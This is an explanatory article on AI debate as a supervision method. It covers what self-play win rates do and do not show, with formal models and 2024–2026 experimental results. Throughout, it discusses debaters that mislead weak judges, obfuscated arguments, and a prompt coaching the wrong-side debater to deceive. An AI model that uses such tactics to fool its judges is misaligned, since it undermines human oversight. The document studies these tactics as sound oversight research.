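# Self-play win rates in AI debate as evidence for the better-supported answer

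## How the win rate of an answer is measured

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions that people cannot reliably check on their own. Most experiments now use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, an arrangement called self-play.

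An experimenter can run a hundred self-play debates on one question and count the verdicts. If the judge picks the same answer in 90 of them, that answer may have the better case. The result could also come from the judge's prior opinion, the order of the speeches, or the model arguing one side less well than it could. How strongly the win rate supports the answer therefore depends partly on what the count measures.

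### The debate

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

One example is the question "Should we interview Eve?", which comes with Eve's résumé and links to her past work. The debater for "yes" might point to an impressive project. The debater for "no" might reply that a colleague did most of it, and the first debater might then cite a record of who wrote which part. The judge may lack the time or expertise to review all of Eve's work, but can probably settle a dispute about one record.

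People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. There are others they can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. For harder tasks, where the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to spot, Irving and colleagues want a second system, as capable as the first, to point it out. The announcement that went with the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The method was meant mainly for training. If it works, a system rewarded for winning debates should learn to give answers that survive criticism. Researchers are still pursuing this idea. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) takes its training signal from a weaker judge model that stays fixed throughout, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak judge marks a stronger model's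 answers more accurately with a debate than without one.

The main change in later experiments is that the experimenter assigns the answers. A debater assigned "no" on the Eve question has to argue "no", whatever the model would say if asked directly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a debate lasts three rounds. Both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and the judge reads the finished transcript. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same format, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 taking three turns each, at most 100 words a turn. The judge also gives an answer before the debate and again after it, since a judge may favour one answer from the start.

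### Win rates of debaters and win rates of answers

Khan and colleagues wanted to know which models argue most persuasively. They take N questions with two candidate answers each. Model D₁ defends the first answer to every question, model D₂ defends the second, and a judge J decides. The win rate of D₁ is

ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) = aᵢ₁}

The term after the summation sign equals 1 when the judge picks D₁'s answer on question i and 0 otherwise, so ω₁ is the fraction of questions that D₁ wins.

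D₁'s win rate is a flawed measure of its skill because, as Khan and colleagues point out, some answers are easier to defend than others, and D₁ may have been assigned the easier ones. They therefore run the debates again with the answers swapped and average the two win rates.

Suppose that in the Eve example, D₁ wins 70% of its debates against D₂ when it argues "yes" and 40% when it argues "no". Averaging the two removes the effect of which answer D₁ defends and gives it a win rate of 55%, so D₁ is slightly more persuasive than D₂. In the same debates, "yes" wins 70% of the time when D₁ defends it and 60% when D₂ does, which gives the answer an average win rate of 65%. Because the debaters exchange sides, this second average removes the effect of the difference in their skill.

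In self-play, only the second reading is available. Suppose D₂ is a copy of D₁, and the judge picks "yes" in a share s of their debates on one question. The model then wins a share s of the debates when it argues "yes" and 1 − s when it argues "no", so the average is one half for every model. The share s, called the side win rate of "yes", can still vary. Its distance from one half is the win-rate asymmetry.

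Researchers use self-play to make the debaters equally strong. For this reason, Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, counts only self-play debates when reporting a judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues add that any bias a judge model has toward its own writing style does no harm here, because the same model writes for both sides. Self-play cancels differences in general skill, but the model may still be better at arguing "yes" than "no" on a particular question for reasons unconnected with Eve. Self-play doesn't remove that difference, or any other difference tied to the answers themselves. It also doesn't remove the effect of position on the page, so both Khan's and Carro's groups also show the judge each debate with the sides exchanged.

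### Judge accuracy is an average of side win rates

On questions with known answers, researchers usually report judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports judge accuracy from debates between copies of one model, and debater win rates from a tournament between different models. In the tournament, every pair debates each question twice, switching sides.

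In self-play, accuracy and side win rate are the same quantity seen at different scales. Let sᵢ be the side win rate of the correct answer on question i. A judge who reads one debate on each of N questions has an expected accuracy of

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

If the correct answers to three questions win 90%, 80% and 40% of the time, the judge's accuracy is the average, 70%. In an early image experiment, two agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see nothing else. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. OpenAI reports that the honest agent won 88.9% of these games, so the judge's accuracy was also 88.9%.

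Every published accuracy figure from self-play is evidence about whether the correct answer tends to win. It is weaker evidence about whether a lopsided record on any single question favors the correct answer, because very different patterns can produce the same average. If accuracy is 80%, the correct answer might win 80% of debates on every question, in which case enough repetitions would reveal the right answer every time. Or it might win every debate on four questions out of five and none on the fifth, so that every record is unanimous but one in five favors the wrong answer. Running a single debate per question can't distinguish these two cases. The digit experiment had some unevenness of this sort. Successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8.

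### How far chance can move a record

The side win rate depends on the question, the model, the judge and the format, and an experimenter can only estimate it from a finite number of debates. If "yes" wins 14 of 20 debates on Eve, the estimate is 70%. But if each debate were a fair coin toss, a split at least that wide, in either direction, would still occur about 12% of the time (two-sided binomial test). The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 48% to 85%. With 70 wins in 100 debates, the estimate is still 70%, but fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that wide less than once in ten thousand attempts, and the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%.

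Selective reporting makes short records even less reliable. Someone who runs 20 debates on each of 100 evenly matched questions should expect about a dozen splits of 14 to 6 or wider. If they report only those, each will look like a real difference between the answers.

These calculations assume that each verdict comes from a new debate on the same question, not from a second judgment of the same transcript or a debate on another question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total variance into the part that arises when a model answers the same question again and the part that arises when the questions change. In debate, the first part has two sources, because both the debaters and the judge may behave differently on a second run.

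**New judgements of one transcript.** *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two judge models compare the same pair of responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The judges were perfectly consistent on about a third of the tasks, but their verdicts were split almost evenly on a few. The test was hard because the paired responses were similar in quality and their order was shuffled between trials, so some of the flips may be order effects. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found similar instability on a set of chatbot questions, where the most consistent judge model tested gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

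Language models choose their words partly at random, so the debater for "yes" may find Eve's best project in one debate and miss it in the next. Direct measurements of this variation in debate are hard to find. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test in which judge models mark answers about office documents, scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much across fresh answers as across fresh markings of the same answers. That ratio probably depends on the panel of judges, and a three-round debate is a different kind of text, but re-judging a few transcripts still seems a poor substitute for generating new ones.

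For a fixed number of verdicts, the estimate of the side win rate is more precise when the verdicts cover more transcripts. Suppose the judge decides for "yes" 90% of the time on half of all transcripts on Eve and 50% of the time on the other half, so the true side win rate is 70%. If an experimenter collects one verdict on each of 100 transcripts, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is 4.6 percentage points. With 20 verdicts on each of five transcripts, it is nearly 10 points. With all 100 verdicts on one transcript, it is about 20 points, and the estimate will be near 90% or near 50% but hardly ever near 70%.

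Variation from using **new questions** matters a great deal for the general claim that lopsided records favour better-supported answers, though not for someone who only wants to know about Eve. A thousand debates about Eve test the general claim on only one question. In Wang's example, a model has an even chance on each of 100 true-or-false questions, so its score has a standard deviation of 5, and two models that score 50 and 52 are not reliably different.

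A side win rate always depends on the particular judge, and running more debates does not remove that dependence. Yagubyan's two judge models reached the same majority verdict on only 76% of tasks. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), consistent differences between judge models accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark's scores at its default settings.

The win rate doesn't measure how strongly the judge favors an answer. In the Arnesen experiments, the judge gives each answer a probability, and the answer above 50% wins. If the judge were 51% sure of "yes" after every debate, "yes" would have a win rate of 100%. Something similar happened with Yagubyan's judges, who often picked a consistent winner between two responses even though the average gap was between 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale when they scored each response separately. Where the judge's probabilities are available,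 their average seems worth reporting alongside the number of wins.

### Log-odds and Elo ratings

Percentages are awkward for comparing influences on a win rate because a side that already wins 90% of its debates can gain at most 10 points. The log-odds of a win rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. For 70% it is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even contest has log-odds of 0, and a 30% win rate has −0.85. On this scale the step from 50% to 60% is about as large as the step from 90% to 93%. Separate influences, such as the evidence and the judge's prior opinion, can then be added together.

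Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same scale in different units. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one player beats the other:

chance that player 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 147 Elo points gives a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−147/400)), which is 70%. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. Khan and colleagues fit the ratings by minimizing the squared error between predicted and observed win rates. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so they fix the rating of one model, Claude 2.1, at zero.

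Each model also gets two Elo ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers. The correct-answer advantage is the first rating minus the second, and it predicts how often the correct side wins in self-play. When a model with a 147-point advantage debates itself, the correct side should win about 70% of the time. This prediction applies to a whole set of questions, and because a model has only one rating per role, the ratings can't show whether Eve is an unusual case.

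### Three meanings of "better supported"

Even measuring the side win rate perfectly would not tell us what it is supposed to indicate. "Yes" might be the better answer about Eve because it is true, meaning she would turn out to be a strong candidate, because the résumé and work samples favour it when weighed correctly, or because an ideal judge would choose it after hearing every argument and reply.

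When the evidence is incomplete, the better-supported answer can be false. Eve may have an excellent file and still be wrong for the job. Irving and colleagues give the extreme example of a coin flip whose result is never revealed. The coin landed heads or tails, but no debate about which can be useful. If heads won 90 out of 100 debates, something other than evidence for heads would have to explain the win rate.

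The ideal judge is harder to define. Irving's group picture all the possible arguments on a question as a tree, in which each claim branches into the replies to it. The reason for the answer is the whole tree. One debate follows a single path through it, but an ideal judge would consider all of it. Such a judge should side with the evidence on factual questions. Whether to interview Eve, however, depends partly on what the employer wants from a new colleague, so two careful judges could read the same file and disagree. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions work that goes further and treats human judgements as defining what is correct. Real judges with full access only approximate the ideal one. When Khan and colleagues gave a strong model the complete story behind each reading-comprehension question, it picked the correct answer 92.5% of the time.

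Debate best fits the meaning of support by the available evidence, since debaters can only use the evidence they have. Experiments instead score against correct answers, because datasets supply those, and they use questions for which the correct answer is almost always the one the evidence supports. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and had called answerable and unambiguous, but Eve's employer has no such panel of readers to screen questions.

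## Why the better-supported answer should win more often

Eve's employer can rely on a lopsided record only if there is some reason for the better-supported answer to win more often. The reason Irving and colleagues propose is that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They present this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### Lying and refuting a lie

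The claim is easiest to see in a counting problem that Irving and colleagues describe. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes. Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. If her total is right, Bob never has a wrong count to point to.

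Most questions don't divide this cleanly. In another example from "AI safety via debate", the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading before Bob's last reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The hope is that strong debaters will keep replying past such points until neither has anything useful to add.

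The best move in a position in the board game Go depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is far too large to examine. A novice can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end of a game. If both players are strong, that one game is evidence about the whole tree. In the same way, one debate between strong debaters should be evidence about the whole tree of arguments.

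The comparison with Go is only as reliable as the judge's final verdict, because debate lacks Go's exact scoring rules. It also assumes that the honest side can find the flaw in a lie, and obfuscated arguments break that assumption.

Lying is also harder when the liar has to commit to one lie. In the digit experiment, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Debaters with assigned answers are committed in the same way, since the one arguing "no" can't switch to a third answer halfway through. It can still change its reasons for "no" from one debate to the next.

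### What self-play estimates

The outcome of perfect play is called the value of the game. Let u(σ₁, σ₂) be the probability that "yes" wins when its debater uses strategy σ₁ and the debater for "no" uses σ₂. The value is

v = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u(σ₁, σ₂)

So v is the win rate that the debater for "yes" can guarantee itself against any opponent, and the debater for "no" can keep it from winning more often than that. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) points out that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the same expected result, so v doesn't depend on which equilibrium the debaters reach.

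A self-play record measures u for the strategies that the model actually uses. If neither debater could raise its win rate by more than ε by arguing differently, the side win rate s satisfies

v − ε ≤ s ≤ v + ε

With a side win rate of 70% and an ε of five points, the value would lie between 65% and 75%. However, we can't learn ε from self-play, because the two copies are evenly matched but have the same blind spots. Suppose neither copy notices that a colleague wrote most of Eve's best project. "Yes" might win 90 debates out of 100, and another thousand debates between the same copies would probably give the same result. A stronger debater could point out the colleague's work and reverse that result.

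Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to perfect play will also be close to honest, sometimes missing an argument but not trying to mislead. They admit this hope is "far from a solid argument".

The value also depends on the judge. If the judge ignores records of who wrote what, the best strategy for "yes" may be to stress the impressive project, and perfect play will lead to a different result. A win rate estimates which answer is easier to defend before that judge, so it can be an excellent estimate of the value and still be poor evidence about Eve.

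### Chosen sides and assigned sides

In the original proposal, both debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. When answers are assigned, one copy has to defend the worse answer, so honesty can't be an equilibrium strategy for both debaters. The remaining question is whether debaters usually expose false claims and convince the judge before the debate ends.

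Irving and colleagues assigned the sides in their digit experiment. They reasoned that if the honest agent beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent that could choose its side would learn to be honest. Debates with assigned sides can therefore be evidence about debates where agents choose, but only if the liar is strong, because a model that argues badly for answers it doesn't believe would make honesty look like a better strategy than it is.

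Even when debaters choose their own answers, the second needs a plausible lie if it must disagree with the first and the first has already given the best answer. The forum essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objects to zero-sum debate partly for this reason and proposes scoring each statement separately. A debater gains one point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous statement, loses two if the opponent then defeats that reply, and may concede at any time. A reply is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be defeated. If lies are much easier to defeat than true statements, debaters should stop lying and concede.

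The essay assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, and that every bad reply to that explanation has one too. This isn't enough by itself, because good arguments may also have replies that fool the judge. After discussion in the comments, the author conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer the new scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under either scoring system.

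In self-play with assigned answers, a debater has no reason to concede. The copy arguing the worse side will keep attacking, even with only a small chance of winning. Both sides may therefore look equally confident in the transcripts, so any advantage of truth has to show up in how often each side wins.

### When truth wins in a formal model

Kovařík and Carey treat the question mathematically. In their general debate game, both debaters see a randomly chosen state of the world. The rest resembles the original game, except that the judge checks the world once before dividing the reward. They call a debate design "truth-promoting" if optimal play leads only to true answers.

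They study a simple version called feature debate. The world is a list of features, w₁, w₂ and so on, and the true answer is a number f(w) between 0 and 1. Each argument reveals one feature. The debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. After each debater has made N arguments, the judge forms a belief f̂, the average value of f over all the worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed. If the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater receives

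u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief wins. With assigned answers, a₁ might be 1 for "yes" and a₂ might be 0 for "no".

A feature debate in which each debater makes N arguments is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more than N features. Suppose Eve deserves an interview if and only if she wrote the code for her main project and holds a work permit, and both are true. With two arguments each, the debater for "yes" can reveal both facts without the opponent's help. Nothing the other debater reveals can then change the judge's belief, so "yes" wins every debate.

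Suppose that Eve deserves an interview only if five claims on her résumé are all true. All five are true, but the judge starts out giving each an even chance, so the judge's initial belief in "yes" is 1/32, or about 3%. With two arguments each, the debater for "yes" can prove two claims and raise that belief to 1/8, while the debater for "no" only has to spend its arguments on other facts. Because 1/8 is still below 1/2, "no" wins every debate, even though it is false, both debaters play perfectly and the judge updates correctly on each fact. With four arguments each, the belief reaches 1/2 and the debate is a tie. With five, "yes" wins every time.

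The example is a numerical version of Kovařík and Carey's "unfair" question. Running more debates of the same length to settle doubts would only confirm the wrong answer.

A debater can also waste the opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The debater for "no" might reveal that one of Eve's references has withdrawn her letter, and the debater for "yes" must then spend a turn showing that the reference withdrew all her letters when she retired. This leaves the judge's view unchanged, but the debater for "yes" has one fewer turn to make the main argument. If each fix takes several turns to explain, the honest side can run out of time.

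Even when pieces of evidence are independent and none is misleading, the length of the debate matters. In this case Kovařík and Carey show that the arguments add up in log-odds. The judge's final belief has log-odds

p₀ + (strength of the N best arguments for "yes") − (strength of the N best arguments for "no")

where p₀ is the log-odds of the judge's initial belief. Take p₀ = 0, and suppose there are six facts in Eve's favour worth 0.5 each and two facts against her worth 1.0 each. Weighed together they give 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, or a 73% chance that "yes" is right. With two arguments each, the debaters reach only 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0, or 27%, and "no" wins. "Yes" needs at least five arguments to come out ahead. A short debate favours the side with a few strong points over the side with many moderate ones. In the three-turn debates of Khan's and Carro's groups, a turn can hold several pieces of evidence,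 so the effect is probably weaker than the count of turns suggests, but a word limit works in the same direction.

### Why a reply's force depends on what it answers

The judge in the five-claim example mistakenly ignores what the debater for "no" chooses not to dispute. If any of Eve's claims were false, that debater could win at once by proving it. When the debater talks about something else instead, a shrewd judge should conclude that all five claims are true. The judge in feature debate never draws this conclusion, because the judge is modeled as treating each revealed fact as if no one had selected it.

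People do seem to draw conclusions from which counterexample a debater picks. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a disagreement about a new band. Michael says the band is good and praises the musician on the far left. The students chose whether it was more persuasive to reply that the musician next to him was terrible or that the one fourth from the left was. About 66% chose the first reply. Pointing to a distant musician suggests that the ones in between played well. In similar experiments, people found evidence about Manila more persuasive than evidence about Brussels as a reply to evidence about Bangkok, and evidence about Tuesday more persuasive than evidence about Thursday as a reply to evidence about Monday.

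Glazer and Rubinstein show that this can be part of the best way to judge, even though it looks like a rhetorical fallacy. Their model has five aspects, each equally likely to favour either side, and the correct verdict is for the side that most aspects favour. Each debater may prove only one aspect, and the second speaks after hearing the first. In Eve's case, the aspects might be five work samples, with "yes" correct if at least three are good.

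A judge who noted only that each side had proved one point would be wrong in 15 of the 32 possible cases, because both sides can prove something unless all five samples are good or all five are bad. The judge does much better with a rule about which replies count. Under one of the best rules, if the debater for "yes" cites sample 1, the debater for "no" must answer with sample 2, sample 3 must be answered with sample 4, and so on. A debater who can't give the required reply has in effect admitted that the sample it called for is good. With this rule, the judge is wrong in only 3 of the 32 cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

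Running more debates would not remove those three errors. For example, when only samples 1 and 2 are good, the debater for "yes" cites sample 1, the opponent can't give the required reply, and "yes" wins every time even though only a minority of the evidence supports it. In any debate too short to bring out all the evidence, there is some risk that the wrong side will win every time, even with perfect debaters and the best possible judge.

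Order also matters under the best rules. Under the rule above, if one debater cites sample 1 and the other cites sample 3, whoever speaks first wins. Kovařík and Carey treat it as a warning that a debate probably isn't tracking the truth if reversing the order of arguments changes the outcome a lot. That seems sensible, but Glazer and Rubinstein's result means that an order effect need not come from careless judging.

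How a language model judge treats an unanswered claim is an open question. One judge model may treat the claim as conceded and another may ignore the lack of a reply, and side win rates would then differ between the judges even on the same transcripts.

### Why a 70% win rate is not a 70% probability of truth

If the debaters argued perfectly and the judge always sided with the better-supported answer, that answer would win 100 debates out of 100, whether the evidence favoured it overwhelmingly or only slightly. A record of 70 to 30 therefore reflects how often the debaters or the judge make mistakes, as well as which answer has more support.

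If the debaters speak in turn and the judge always reacts to the same transcript in the same way, perfect play has a definite winner, so the value of the game, v, is either 0 or 1. Suppose the side win rate of "yes" is 70%. If v is 1, the debater for "yes" is missing a way of arguing that would raise its win rate by at least 30 percentage points. If v is 0, the debater for "no" is missing one that would raise its win rate by at least 70. The smaller oversight may seem more likely, which is a reason to lean towards "yes", but the win rate alone can't rule out the larger one.

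Chess shows the effect of players' errors without the complication of a judge, because the rules settle who won. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports games that the program AlphaZero played against itself under the ordinary rules and nine variants. A win counted as one point and a draw as half. In ordinary chess, White scored 51.8% over 10,000 games at one second a move and 50.8% over 1,000 games at one minute a move. White's score fell with more thinking time in all ten versions, and the share of draws rose.

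Many players believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, White's 51.8% means that Black's mistakes do slightly more damage than White's when both have to move quickly, presumably because Black's position is harder to play. It isn't the probability that White has a winning position.

Individual openings can produce much more lopsided records. The King's Gambit gave Black a substantial advantage at one second a move, but most games ended in draws in preliminary tests with longer thinking times. In a variant where pawns can move sideways, fast games with the Chigorin Defence favoured White, and White won every game in a small sample at one minute a move. A lopsided record can therefore even out or become completely one-sided as the players improve. Debates could show either pattern if the debaters had more time to think or were replaced by stronger models, although a better debater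 may also be better at misleading the judge.

Debate win rates can also be intermediate because judges are inconsistent, as Yagubyan's repeated trials showed, and because a losing debater has a reason to take risks. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, which lowers their expected score but raises their chance of winning. A debater might do the same with a confusing or misleading argument. Both effects tend to move win rates towards 50%, so "yes" may have only a modest lead even when the evidence for it is strong.

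Converting an answer's win rate into the probability that it is better supported requires information about other questions. Suppose that across many comparable questions, the better-supported answer wins 70% of its debates on four questions out of five and 30% on the fifth. An answer that wins 70% of its debates then has an 80% chance of being better supported. If the better-supported answer won 70% of its debates on every question, the chance would be 100%. If it won 70% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, the chance would be 50%, and the win rate would provide no evidence however many debates were run.

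## Results on questions with known answers

Experimenters can check how win rates relate to correct answers by running debates on questions with known answers. When a model debates itself on such questions, the correct side has usually won more than half of the debates. The largest studies date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so their exact percentages may not hold for current models. Two experiments from 2026 add cases in which the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

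### Reading questions with a hidden text

Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long texts. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two answers and the debate transcript. The wrong answer was the one that earlier readers had named as the best decoy. A program marked the debaters' quotations that matched the story exactly.

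The tournament had 20 debater configurations, built from four language models. Some used best-of-N sampling, in which the model drafted several versions of a speech and a second model kept the most persuasive one. In others, a critic suggested improvements and the debater rewrote its speech. Models were more persuasive when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for models with higher overall ratings. Khan's group then had each configuration debate itself on 400 different questions, and the judge was again more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

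When copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other, choosing each speech from 16 drafts, the correct side won 76% of debates before a model judge and 88% before human judges. These win rates correspond to advantages of about 200 and 350 Elo points for the correct answer. Among judges who saw only the question and the two answers, models picked the correct answer 48% of the time and people 60%.

Judge accuracy fell as models became more persuasive in consultancy, a format in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. Best-of-N sampling in this format helped wrong answers more than right ones. The growing advantage of right answers in debate seems to depend on the judge hearing both sides.

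The 76% and 88% figures come from only 47 questions. If the results differ a lot between questions, the standard error could be as large as six percentage points for the first figure and five for the second. The correct side's lead is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but small differences from other studies' percentages mean little.

### What a naive rate near one half rules out

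The model judge picked the correct answer 48% of the time without a debate and 76% of the time with one. Its prior opinions didn't favour correct answers overall, so they can't have produced the average asymmetry. The case is a little weaker for the human judges, since their 60% without a debate is above chance and comes from a separate set of 24 questions. In log-odds, that 60% is 0.4 and their 88% with debates is 2.0, so most of the difference from an even split still seems to come from the debates.

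However, a naive judge can average near 50% and still strongly favour one answer on individual questions. Suppose it picks the correct answer 88% of the time on half the questions and 12% of the time on the other half, for an overall rate of 50%. If each debate adds 2 units of log-odds in favour of the correct answer, the correct side wins 98% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, for an average of 74%.

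If the debates add only 1 unit, the win rates are 95% and 27%. The average of 61% is still above one half, but on half the questions a long series of debates would favour the wrong answer. Interpreting the record on Eve requires knowing the naive judge's opinion about Eve, which can't be inferred from a naive rate averaged over many candidates.

### Tasks where the judge can see everything

Debate has an unusually clear purpose on hidden-text questions, because the debaters can supply information that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three had a hidden text, one combined text with images, and five were "closed" tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

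The test of the correct-answer advantage used only opening arguments, written by five debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings drawn equally from the tasks. All five debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill on hidden-text tasks but showed no clear trend on closed ones. A weaker judge, Gemini Pro 1.0, produced somewhat similar ratings.

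The rating differences in Kenton and colleagues' study aren't directly comparable with those in Khan's. Kenton's group divide the differences by 500 in the Elo formula, while Khan's group divide by 400, so a 100-point lead predicts a 61% win rate in Kenton's study and 64% in Khan's. For most multiple-choice questions, Kenton's group also picked the wrong answer at random, which probably made the correct answer easier to defend than it was against the strongest wrong answer.

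On closed tasks, the correct side's success is also harder to credit to the debate. A judge that already knows some mathematics will often pick the correct answer whatever the debaters write. The fair comparison is with the same judge answering alone, and by that standard the benefit of debate mostly disappeared:

- GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate with a debate than without one (p = 0.037).
- For Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference was too small to separate from chance (p = 0.1).
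- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, was less accurate with a debate.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was also less accurate with a debate on closed tasks, and gained nothing from debates even when the text was hidden.

Khan and colleagues had seen something similar in preliminary work with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate beat the best method of having the model answer alone on only one of ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue persuasively for either side.

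The correct side can win more than half of debates even when debating doesn't help the judge, or makes the judge less accurate. If a judge picks the right answer 85% of the time alone and 80% of the time after a debate, the correct side still wins 80% of the debates.

### Evidence, replies and concessions

The theoretical case for debate relies on refutation, but in these experiments the correct side's advantage seems to have come mostly from somewhere else.

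Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against itself, also using QuALITY questions whose source text was hidden from the judge. They rewarded each speech according to the judge's final confidence in that speaker's answer, without using the correct answer. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶).

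The debaters' general skill rose much more than the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. The trained model beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates, a lead of about 270 Elo points. At accuracies between 70% and 80%, a gain of 4 percentage points corresponds to an increase of only about 40 Elo points in the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. Most of what the model learned must have helped it argue for wrong answers as well as right ones.

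Arnesen's group tested whether replies mattered by also showing the judge two sets of speeches written by copies that couldn't see each other's arguments. The judge was 75% accurate, compared with 77% for real debates. Debates with a single turn, which leave no room for replies, were as useful as debates with two. Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting three rounds to one had no significant effect, and Khan's model judges did best after one or two rounds.

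Quotations seem to have mattered more than arguments. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judge was most accurate when debaters could present only quotations from the story, less accurate when they could present both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when they could present only arguments. Writing in their own words gave debaters on the wrong side more opportunity to mislead. The debaters in the Arnesen experiments nearly doubled the number of words they quoted as they learned to win.

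The simplest explanation is that the story contains better passages for the correct answer, and that a judge who sees the best passages from each side can often tell which side has the better support. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a win rate to reflect the evidence, but it depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, the wrong side could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Eve's file could supply verified passages about her work, but perhaps not about how well she would get on with her colleagues.

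Replies might matter more if the debaters were better at them. Khan's group read every debate that a human judge had decided wrongly. In 67% of them the correct debater had used the evidence poorly, often by missing a passage that would have settled the question, and in 26% it hadn't responded adequately to its opponent (a debate could have more than one fault).

Another cause is that models trained to be honest sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, which makes the judge's decision easy regardless of the strength of the evidence. Khan's group once gave the wrong side its own prompt with advice on how to deceive, and accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the incorrect answer. The group put much effort into rewording prompts to prevent concessions, and chose tempting wrong answers partly for the same reason.

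Concessions raise the correct side's win rate only where the model already recognises the correct answer. On a question the model gets wrong, the debater defending the truth might concede instead, which would skew the win rate towards the model's wrong answer.

### Invented worlds and a much weaker judge

A 2026 experiment used questions about invented worlds so that the judge couldn't rely on background knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge, either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, couldn't see the description.

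In some versions, the judge could also choose claims from the debate and ask another copy of the 70B model, which could read the description, whether the text supported them.

| Fact checks allowed | Wrong side's win rate, 70B judge | Wrong side's win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

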